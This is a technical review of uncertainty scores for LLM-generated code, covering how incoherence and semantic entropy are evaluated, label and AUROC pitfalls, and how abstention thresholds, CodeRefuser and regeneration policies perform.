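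The comparison of running times used 1,000 inputs for incoherence and ten for SDE. More inputs should improve incoherence's results, or at least not worsen them. It is unclear whether the AUROCs also come from 1,000 inputs, because the paper's default is ten.

The estimate of incoherence is noisier than SDE because it draws one random pair of programs per input, while SDE uses every pair of groups on every input. Suppose ten programs split eight to two, and the two groups differ on one input in ten. A random pair differs on that input with probability 0.32. With ten inputs, the estimate is therefore zero 68% of the time, the same as for a task with full agreement, so noise could seriously distort the results. With 1,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.032, give or take 0.005, so noise could have very little effect.

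Even ten inputs would not explain why the incoherence results differ between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, since the same kind of noise should have affected both models about equally. The two models have almost identical results for every other method, but their AUROCs for incoherence differ by 0.135, and the Pearson correlations between incoherence and the share of tests passed are −0.26 and −0.02.

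Results from Valentin and colleagues, who proposed incoherence, also suggest that it can do better. For GPT-4o on MBPP, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 between incoherence and error. For GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, SDE's correlation with the share of tests passed was −0.60. This comparison is rough because the models and targets differ and the first figure benefits from shared samples. But on LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues report correlations between −0.06 and −0.30 for incoherence.

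A mistake in the implementation would explain all this, but nothing in the published results identifies one. Testing for it directly would take little work because the programs' outputs already exist. One can average over all pairs, instead of drawing pairs at random, and check whether the result is twice the SDE. Until someone does this, the gap is poor evidence that graded distance is better than incoherence.

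### Are the labels right?

AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers as correct or wrong. For code, the usual weakness is incomplete tests, which let wrong programs pass. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to catch these programs. It uses a language model to generate test inputs, then mutates them according to their types. It expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, and the pass rates of the models they examined fell by up to 29%.

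Missing tests can make an uncertainty score look worse or better than it is. If no test in the ages example contains a 60, programs from group B pass and count as correct. If the probe inputs do contain a 60, the score will reflect disagreement about an answer labeled correct, and a justified warning will count against it. If the probe inputs are variations on the same weak tests, they may also lack a 60. Nine of the ten programs then form one group and pass, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.33. The score and the labels now agree because neither the probe inputs nor the tests expose the bug. Labeling the programs with stronger tests than those used to generate the probe inputs would reveal this.

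Text answers are harder to label as correct or incorrect than code because they can't be run. Many studies instead compare the answer with a reference by word overlap. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), for example, counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L similarity to the reference is at least 0.5. With the reference "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, so it counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "2 October 1998" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998" and counts as correct.

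*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from a language model, which agree better with human judgment. The AUROC of detection methods for Llama and Mistral models on question answering dropped sharply under the language model's labels, so part of the methods' apparent success came from the ROUGE-L labels. A bias toward short answers could be one cause. Longer answers tend to form more groups, so their entropy is higher, and ROUGE-L more often marks them as wrong.

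Bad labels can also change the ranking of methods, depending on the kind of error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that random errors affect all methods equally when there are enough answers, while biased errors affect some methods more than others, and their effect grows with the share of answers they distort. ROUGE and BLEU disagreed substantially with each other and with a model judge, and the paper shows that someone could move a favoured method up the ranking by choosing the labelling rule.

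Model judges can also be unreliable. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), using judges with an F1 score below 0.3 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) barely lowered the AUROC of the worst of seven uncertainty methods and sometimes raised it. With these judges, that method ranked between second and fourth. A study that uses a model to label programs that can't be run should therefore report how often the judge agrees with real tests on programs that can.

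### Mixed difficulty and small samples

An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to similar tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A score of 0 for every easy task and 1 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each half.

Difficulty explains some of DSDE's AUROC on LiveCodeBench, but it doesn't explain its lead over HonestCoder. He and colleagues report that DSDE is ahead in all 12 combinations of model and difficulty level. For GPT-4o-mini, its lead is 0.15 on easy problems, 0.18 on medium ones and 0.26 on hard ones.

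Such a check is necessary because pooling data can reverse which of two scores looks better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalysed 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 questions from four collections, all answered by the same model. For some pairs of scores, one was better on every collection but worse on some mixture of them. This can happen because pooling also compares wrong answers from one collection with correct answers from another, and a score may be higher on one collection for reasons unrelated to correctness. In one case, shifting about 13% of the weight between collections was enough to put the otherwise worse score ahead by 0.01 AUROC, and on data held back for confirmation, the shift needed was about 17%.

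*Pinocchio* (2026) uses a stricter test, which needs several answers to each question. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the answers to the same question, and recalculates the AUROC many times. The results show the AUROC a predictor could reach if its scores reflected only how hard each question is. On sampled programs, SDE could not beat this baseline, because it gives all ten programs for a task the same value and shuffling would leave its AUROC unchanged. DSDE could beat it, because its values for the same task vary by group (0.14, 0.20 and 0.72 in the ages example).

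AUROC is unstable when there are few failures, but chance alone is unlikely to explain DSDE's AUROC of 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems. He and colleagues attribute this result to the rarity of failures. If about a third of the 1,055 problems are easy, there were around 16 failures, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. That puts 0.48 more than three standard errors below the 0.73 that DSDE reached for Claude on medium problems. Claude may repeat its few mistakes on easy problems in every sample, and no measure of disagreement can detect such mistakes.

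A p-value can show whether a result comes from as many tasks as the reader assumes. For a correlation $r$ over $n$ tasks, the test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

Sharma and David report a correlation of −0.24 for CodeGen on the easy problems, with a p-value of 0.02. With all 239 easy problems, the p-value would be about 0.0002. It would be 0.02 with about 94 problems, and the p-value reported for another of CodeGen's correlations, −0.31, matches about 99, so some problems may have been left out of the analysis. But the paper also reports a p-value of 0.82 for a correlation of 0.11 on the 332 medium problems, when it should be about 0.045. Missing problems could explain that only if almost none were left. The correlations may still be right, but their statistical significance needs to be recalculated.

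### A short checklist

- Find the exact target, and whether each data point is an answer, a task or a model.
- For a yes-or-no target, compare the Spearman correlation with $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, and ask how many scores are tied.
- If the target is a pass rate, ask for a result in which the score and the pass rate come from separate samples.
- Find out where the probe inputs came from, and use the result without benchmark seeds if there is one.
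- Compare each rival's result with its original paper, and look for differences in formula, samples, inputs and crash rules.
- Check how the labels were made, and whether stronger tests change the ranking of methods.
- Look for AUROC within each level of difficulty, and for a simple baseline that knows only the difficulty.
- Count the rarer outcome, usually the failures. With fewer than about 20, treat AUROC as a rough indication.

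## Acting on the score: withholding, choosing and repairing answers

An uncertainty score affects what a user receives only if there is a rule for using it. The simplest rule is to show the served answer if its score is at or below a chosen threshold and withhold it otherwise. Other rules use the samples, by showing a different one or asking the model to try again.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system shows an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it shows. The table uses ten invented tasks, sorted by uncertainty score. Each increase in the threshold adds one more answer to those shown.

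| Threshold | Answer it lets in | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Correct | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | Correct | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | Wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.14 | Correct | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.20 | Correct | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.30 | Correct | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.44 | Correct | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
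| 0.72 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Showing every answer gives an error rate of 40%. Tightening the threshold to 0.30 withholds four answers, three of them wrong, and cuts the error rate to 17%. Tightening it further raises the error rate at first, because it withholds correct answers but still shows the wrong one with a score of 0.10. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that tightening the threshold can't raise the error rate on average if the score is the true log-odds of being correct. Real scores are not the true log-odds, and a mistake that all the samples share can pass any threshold.

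The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) summarises all the thresholds at once, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains, and lower is better. In this example, AURC is roughly the average of the ten risks, 0.22. A perfect ordering of these tasks would give 0.11, and a random one would give 0.40 on average. AURC also depends on how often the model is wrong overall, so it can't be used to compare scores across models with different pass rates.

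Ten tasks are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to choose a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting a risk computed from fewer than 50 shown answers. Even with 50 answers, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Ren and colleagues drew these curves for eight models on HumanEval. Their execution-based score had the smallest area for every model, and withholding the most uncertain 10% to 20% of answers lowered the error rate steeply. How far the error rate can fall depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 42% of the time, so withholding 20% of its answers would leave an error rate of 28% even if every withheld answer were wrong.

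### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct answer costs the user nothing, a wrong one costs $c_{\text{wrong}}$ and a withheld one costs $c_{\text{withheld}}$. With $p$ the chance that the answer is wrong, Chow's rule is to show it if

$$p \cdot c_{\text{wrong}} < c_{\text{withheld}}$$

If writing a function by hand takes 20 minutes, and finding a bug in the model's function and then rewriting the function takes an hour, the model's function is worth showing when its chance of being wrong is below one in three.

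Most of the scores in this field are not probabilities, so Chow's rule doesn't apply to them directly. One can instead try each threshold on tasks with known outcomes and add up the costs. In the ten-task example, with a cost of 1 per withheld answer, the best choice changes quickly:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Best number of answers to show | Total cost | Cost of showing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
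| 1.5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the same trade-off into a utility. With $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers shown out of $N$ tasks, and $t$ the accuracy at which showing an answer just breaks even, it is

$$U = \frac{(1-t)\,C - t\,E}{N} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - t)$$

Withholding every answer scores 0. If a wrong answer is three times as bad as a withheld one, $t = 2/3$. Showing six of the ten answers then scores 0.10, and showing all ten scores −0.07, which is worse than having no system.

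When it is hard to estimate how much harm a wrong or withheld answer would do, designers can instead set a limit on the risk and have the system show as many answers as possible within it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central problem in calibrating such a system.

### Abstention tests on code

Sharma and David tested a threshold on GPT-3.5's answers to LiveCodeBench problems. Because wrong answers far outnumbered correct ones, they removed some of the wrong ones at random. They then used one half of the data to choose the threshold that maximised accuracy, the share of answers correctly shown or withheld. They tested that threshold on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

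| Score | Accuracy | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic entropy, length-normalised | 81.2% | 0.01% | 17.5% |
| Symbolic entropy, equal weights | 77.8% | 0.01% | 20.3% |
| Model's own probability | 36.5% | 26.8% | 37.3% |

The figure of 0.01% can't be right, because even one problem out of 831 is 0.12%, and the test used fewer than 831. The three outcomes in each row should also add up to 100%, but they add up to 98.7% in the first row and 98.1% in the second. The missing 1.3% and 1.9% suggest that 0.01 is a proportion, meaning about 1%. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 0.02%, which would match the second row's missing 1.9% if 0.02 is also a proportion.

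An error of 1% would still be good, but removing wrong answers makes the rule look better than it would in use. If half of the remaining answers were correct, the rule showed 65% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so about 3% of the answers shown were wrong. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved only 31% of LiveCodeBench. If only 31% of the answers were correct, about 6% of those shown by the same rule would be wrong.

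The comparison with the model's own probability is also weaker than it looks. On any set of answers, either showing them all or withholding them all is the right decision for at least half of them. A rule with 36.5% accuracy therefore does worse than the better of these two policies, neither of which uses a score. This suggests a problem with how the threshold carried over between the two halves.

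He et al. chose thresholds for GPT-4o-mini so that the system would show at most 5% of the wrong answers (the false-positive rate). On held-out problems it showed 6.4% of them on average, and 74.5% of its decisions to show or withhold an answer were correct. Since GPT-4o-mini solved 49% of the problems, these figures imply that the system showed about 55% of the correct answers. They also imply that about 11% of the answers it showed were wrong, roughly twice what a user might expect from a 5% limit on false positives. Relaxing the limit to 20% changed little, because the most accurate threshold was already strict.

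The same kind of test also shows that one score works no better than withholding answers at random. When Wei and colleagues grouped Qwen3-8B's programs with an entailment model and allowed 5% of the wrong answers through, the system accepted 5.0% of the correct ones. When they allowed 10%, it accepted 10.0%.

### CodeRefuser: a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that met its limit on past tasks may miss it on new ones, as He and colleagues' 6.4% shows. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRefuser, which has a statistical guarantee and judges whole tasks instead of single answers. Its measure of risk, $H@k$, is the chance that $k$ programs picked from the samples are all wrong, which is 1 minus the usual estimate of pass@k. The model should refuse a task if $H@k$ exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$ (by default, $k$ is 3 and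 $\alpha$ is 0.2). In the ages example, six of ten programs are correct, so $H@3$ is 4/120, or 0.03, and the model should attempt the task. This standard is lenient for someone who sees only one program, because the model should also attempt a task on which half of all samples fail, where $H@3$ is about 0.125.

On a new task nobody knows how many samples are correct, so CodeRefuser estimates the risk from agreement. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases, and programs that give identical outputs on all the tests form a group. Some generated tests are invalid, such as a negative $n$ when the task is to compute the $n$-th Fibonacci number, and would split correct programs into different groups. To remove such tests, CodeRefuser filters them in two steps:

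1. It discards every test on which the share of failing programs exceeds a limit $\lambda_1$.
2. It sorts the remaining tests by the entropy of the programs' outputs and discards those with the highest entropy, but only if the entropy exceeds $\lambda_3$, and never more than a share $\lambda_2$ of the tests.

The second step has a cap because varied outputs can also mean that the model is unsure. In the ages example, the outputs on [60, 75] have an entropy of 0.90, compared with 0.33 or less on the other four inputs, so a filter that may discard one test in five would discard the only input that separates group A from group B. In the experiments, the filter still raised precision in all 16 comparisons, so invalid tests were apparently the bigger problem.

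CodeRefuser then scores the groups in one of two modes. In cluster-ratio mode, it refuses the task if the largest group's share of the programs is below $\lambda_{\text{score}}$. The ages example, where that share is 0.6, passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. In semantic-entropy mode, it refuses if the entropy over the groups exceeds $\lambda_{\text{score}}$. Zhou and colleagues' printed formula for this mode averages over groups without weighting them, like the first estimator of semantic entropy. If their code does the same, a threshold of 1 would refuse a nine-to-one split but accept an even two-way split.

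### What the guarantee covers

To set the four thresholds, CodeRefuser needs a calibration set of tasks that have real tests. The method comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), a general framework for controlling the errors of a finished model. For each candidate setting of the thresholds, one computes the average risk $\hat R$ on the $m$ calibration tasks. An attempted task counts with its $H@k$ and a refused task counts as zero. One then tests the hypothesis that the true average exceeds $\alpha$. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple way to do this, gives for $\hat R$ below $\alpha$

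$$\text{p-value} = \exp\!\big(-2m(\alpha - \hat R)^2\big)$$

Testing many settings makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so each has to pass a stricter test. With $|\Lambda|$ candidate settings and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, a setting is valid if its p-value is at most $\delta/|\Lambda|$. When Zhou and colleagues checked the guarantee, they used the valid setting that refused the fewest tasks.

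A small calibration set makes the system refuse more often. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 candidates, the p-value must be at most 0.001. Zhou and colleagues calibrated on 60% of each benchmark, about 98 tasks for HumanEval and 580 for MBPP. By Hoeffding's inequality, a tolerance of 0.2 would then require a measured risk of at most 0.01 on HumanEval and 0.12 on MBPP. Sharper inequalities need less margin, but they don't eliminate the effect of a small calibration set.

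With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration tasks, the average risk on new tasks is at most $\alpha$. This assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and are independent of each other. The scoring assumes that each task has one right output per input.

The guarantee is weaker because the average includes refused tasks, which count as having zero risk. If the system refuses 30% of tasks, an overall average of 0.2 allows an average of 0.29 on those it attempts. If it refuses 80%, it could fail every task it attempts and still meet the limit. Zhou and colleagues also restate the guarantee for individual tasks, claiming that any attempted task has an $H@k$ below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. A bound on the average doesn't imply this stronger claim. More than 90% of tasks in their experiments stayed below the limit, but if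 that count includes refused tasks, it overstates how safe the attempted ones were.

A bound on the error rate among the answers shown is closer to what users need. *Learn then Test* includes one for image classification. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, derived one for code, also assuming that tasks are independent and come from one distribution. They label a program correct if it passes at least a chosen share of the tests a fuzzer can generate, with a margin for the limited number of tests. Choosing that share needs care, because a program from group B gives the right output on four of the five probe inputs.

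### CodeRefuser's results

Precision here is the share of refused tasks that the model should have refused, judged by 256 samples and the real tests. The table compares CodeRefuser in cluster-ratio mode with the best of five other methods. The last column shows precision on HumanEval with thresholds calibrated on MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval: rival → CodeRefuser | MBPP: rival → CodeRefuser | Calibrated on MBPP, tested on HumanEval |
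|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 49% → 72% | 41% → 66% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 24% → 73% | 39% → 49% | 41% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% → 92% | 71% → 79% | 92% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41% → 61% | 38% → 69% | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 26.5 percentage points, but this matches the average on HumanEval alone, and the average on MBPP is 18.4. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-Coder, is based on very few tasks. The precision and F1 score for that model imply that CodeRefuser refused only about 43% of the tasks it should have. About 12 of the 66 test tasks should have been refused, so CodeRefuser made roughly seven refusals, of which five were correct.

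One rival method estimated $H@k$ directly from tests the model wrote, including their expected outputs. Its precision for DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval was 39%, barely above the 36% that refusing every task would give. Comparing programs with each other worked much better than relying on the model's predicted outputs.

To meet the tolerance of 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, CodeRefuser refused 30% of tasks. A rule based on perplexity, a measure of average token probability, refused more than 80%. Any rule that refuses that many tasks meets the tolerance even if all its answers are wrong, because it answers fewer than 20% of tasks.

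### Choosing a different sample

Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, a system can look for a better one among the samples it already has. The usual way is to take a program from the largest group. Wei and colleagues take the longest program in that group, simply to have a fixed rule. Ren and colleagues treat their agreement matrix as a graph, with its entries $W_{ij}$ as the weights of the links between programs, and choose the most central program. A program's centrality $v_i$ is high if it agrees with other central programs:

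$$v_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_1} \sum_j W_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. In the ages example, scaling the highest value to 1 gives 1 for programs in A, 0.92 for B and 0.24 for C, so the choice is the same as by majority.

Voting and centrality can select different programs. Suppose four of ten programs behave identically, and the other six form two groups of three. Programs within each group behave identically, and the two groups agree with each other on 80% of inputs but never with the four. Voting selects one of the four because they form the largest group, while centrality selects one of the six because each has a higher average agreement with the other programs. At most three of those six can be correct if each input has only one right output, since the two groups disagree on 20% of inputs.

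Ren and colleagues report that the central program was correct on more than 80% of tasks in many cases, and on more than 90% for strong models such as GPT-4.1-mini. They count only tasks on which at least one of the 100 samples was correct, so these figures can be higher than the accuracy a user would see across all tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, an accuracy above 90% may be no improvement over picking a sample at random. The model's pass@1 was 94% over all tasks, so a random sample was correct at least 94% of the time on the tasks counted.

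Selection can help more when the model solves a task less often but its wrong answers differ from one another. Allamanis and Yin's gain of four percentage points is a more cautious estimate of how much selection helps.

### Asking the model to try again

Rakasi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty can tell a system when to regenerate an answer. They used three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters and first measured how well five signals correlated with passing the tests on HumanEval:

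| Signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Stated confidence | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Token entropy over reworded prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| "P(True)" | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

In this study, "P(True)" is the share of samples that pass the benchmark's tests, so its correlation with passing them is close to circular. That is why it did best on two models, though the probe did better on DeepSeek. The appendix plots P(True) for a different DeepSeek model, which solved only 6 of 100 tasks, so the value of 0.30 may not belong to the model named in the table.

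The probes are small neural networks that predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. One version reads the model's internal activations near the end of the finished program, and another reads them before the model starts writing. The probes correlate only weakly with correctness, at least partly because they predicted the entropy label imperfectly, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.89, and because entropy itself is an imperfect guide to correctness. The probes that did well in Gros and Devanbu's study learned directly from labels of right and wrong code.

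Rakasi and colleagues then used the probes in two correction policies and compared them with a third that runs the tests:

- **Adaptive decoding.** If the early probe reports high uncertainty, the model switches to a slower method of choosing tokens.
- **Uncertainty-based regeneration.** If the later probe reports high uncertainty, the model writes new programs until the score falls below the threshold, for at most five attempts.
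- **Verification-based regeneration.** The model writes new programs until one passes all the tests, again for at most five attempts.

The table gives pass@1 under each policy.

| Model and benchmark | No correction | Adaptive decoding | Uncertainty-based | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HumanEval | 39% | 42% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 61% | 55% | 58% | 87% |
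| Llama, BigCodeBench | 27% | 25% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | 30% | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, BigCodeBench | 18% | 19% | 24% | 38% |

In the study by Rakasi and colleagues, uncertainty-based regeneration lowered accuracy in five of six cases, and adaptive decoding lowered it in four of six. A version of the abstract on the conference website gives 11 of 12 and 10 of 12, but the tables don't support those figures.

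The evidence is thin for Rakasi and colleagues' claim that weak signals are "actively harmful" when used alone to trigger corrections. The HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so each one counts for 3.2 percentage points. Over both benchmarks and all three models, uncertainty-based regeneration solved seven fewer problems out of 558, and adaptive decoding solved twelve fewer. It is clearer that neither method helped, and regeneration took 2.5 to 4.6 times the original running time, while adaptive decoding took 1.9 to 10.1 times.

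Regeneration probably brings no benefit here, because it helps only if the new program is correct more often than the one it replaces. The original was the model's most probable output, and the replacement was a random sample from the same model for the same task. Unless the score can be used to distinguish correct replacements from incorrect ones, replacing the original is at best neutral.

The gains of 6 to 26 percentage points from verification show how much an oracle helps. The policy stops when a program passes the same tests that determine its grade, so it can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. Someone without tests can't use it. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when a more demanding check is worthwhile, but they did not try this in their experiments.

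The disagreement can reduce the work such a check takes. In the ages example, a system could ask the user whether a person aged exactly 60 should count. The user's reply would settle which of the two large groups is right, which resampling cannot do.

### When to reset the threshold

A threshold fitted to one model and one set of tasks may be wrong for another, even if the score separates right from wrong answers equally well. Suppose a threshold shows 70% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones:

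| Share of all answers that are correct | Error rate among shown answers | Share of withheld answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 75% |

The error rate nearly triples when the tasks get harder. With a better model, the threshold becomes too strict, since three of every four withheld programs would have worked. In practice the 70% and 10% also change, because stronger models may repeat more of their mistakes in every sample.

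When CodeRefuser was transferred from MBPP to HumanEval, its precision held up for three models but fell from 73% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder, although Zhou and colleagues found no significant decline overall. Rakasi and colleagues likewise attribute part of adaptive decoding's failure to thresholds that came from a different dataset.

Changing the number of sampled programs, the temperature or the probe inputs also shifts the scores. For example, entropy is higher on average with ten programs than with five, so a threshold fitted using five would withhold more answers when used with ten.

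Checking a threshold on a new mix of tasks requires some tasks with real tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of shown answers are wrong, one needs to test at least 59 shown answers and find them all correct. If one is wrong, the minimum rises to 93.
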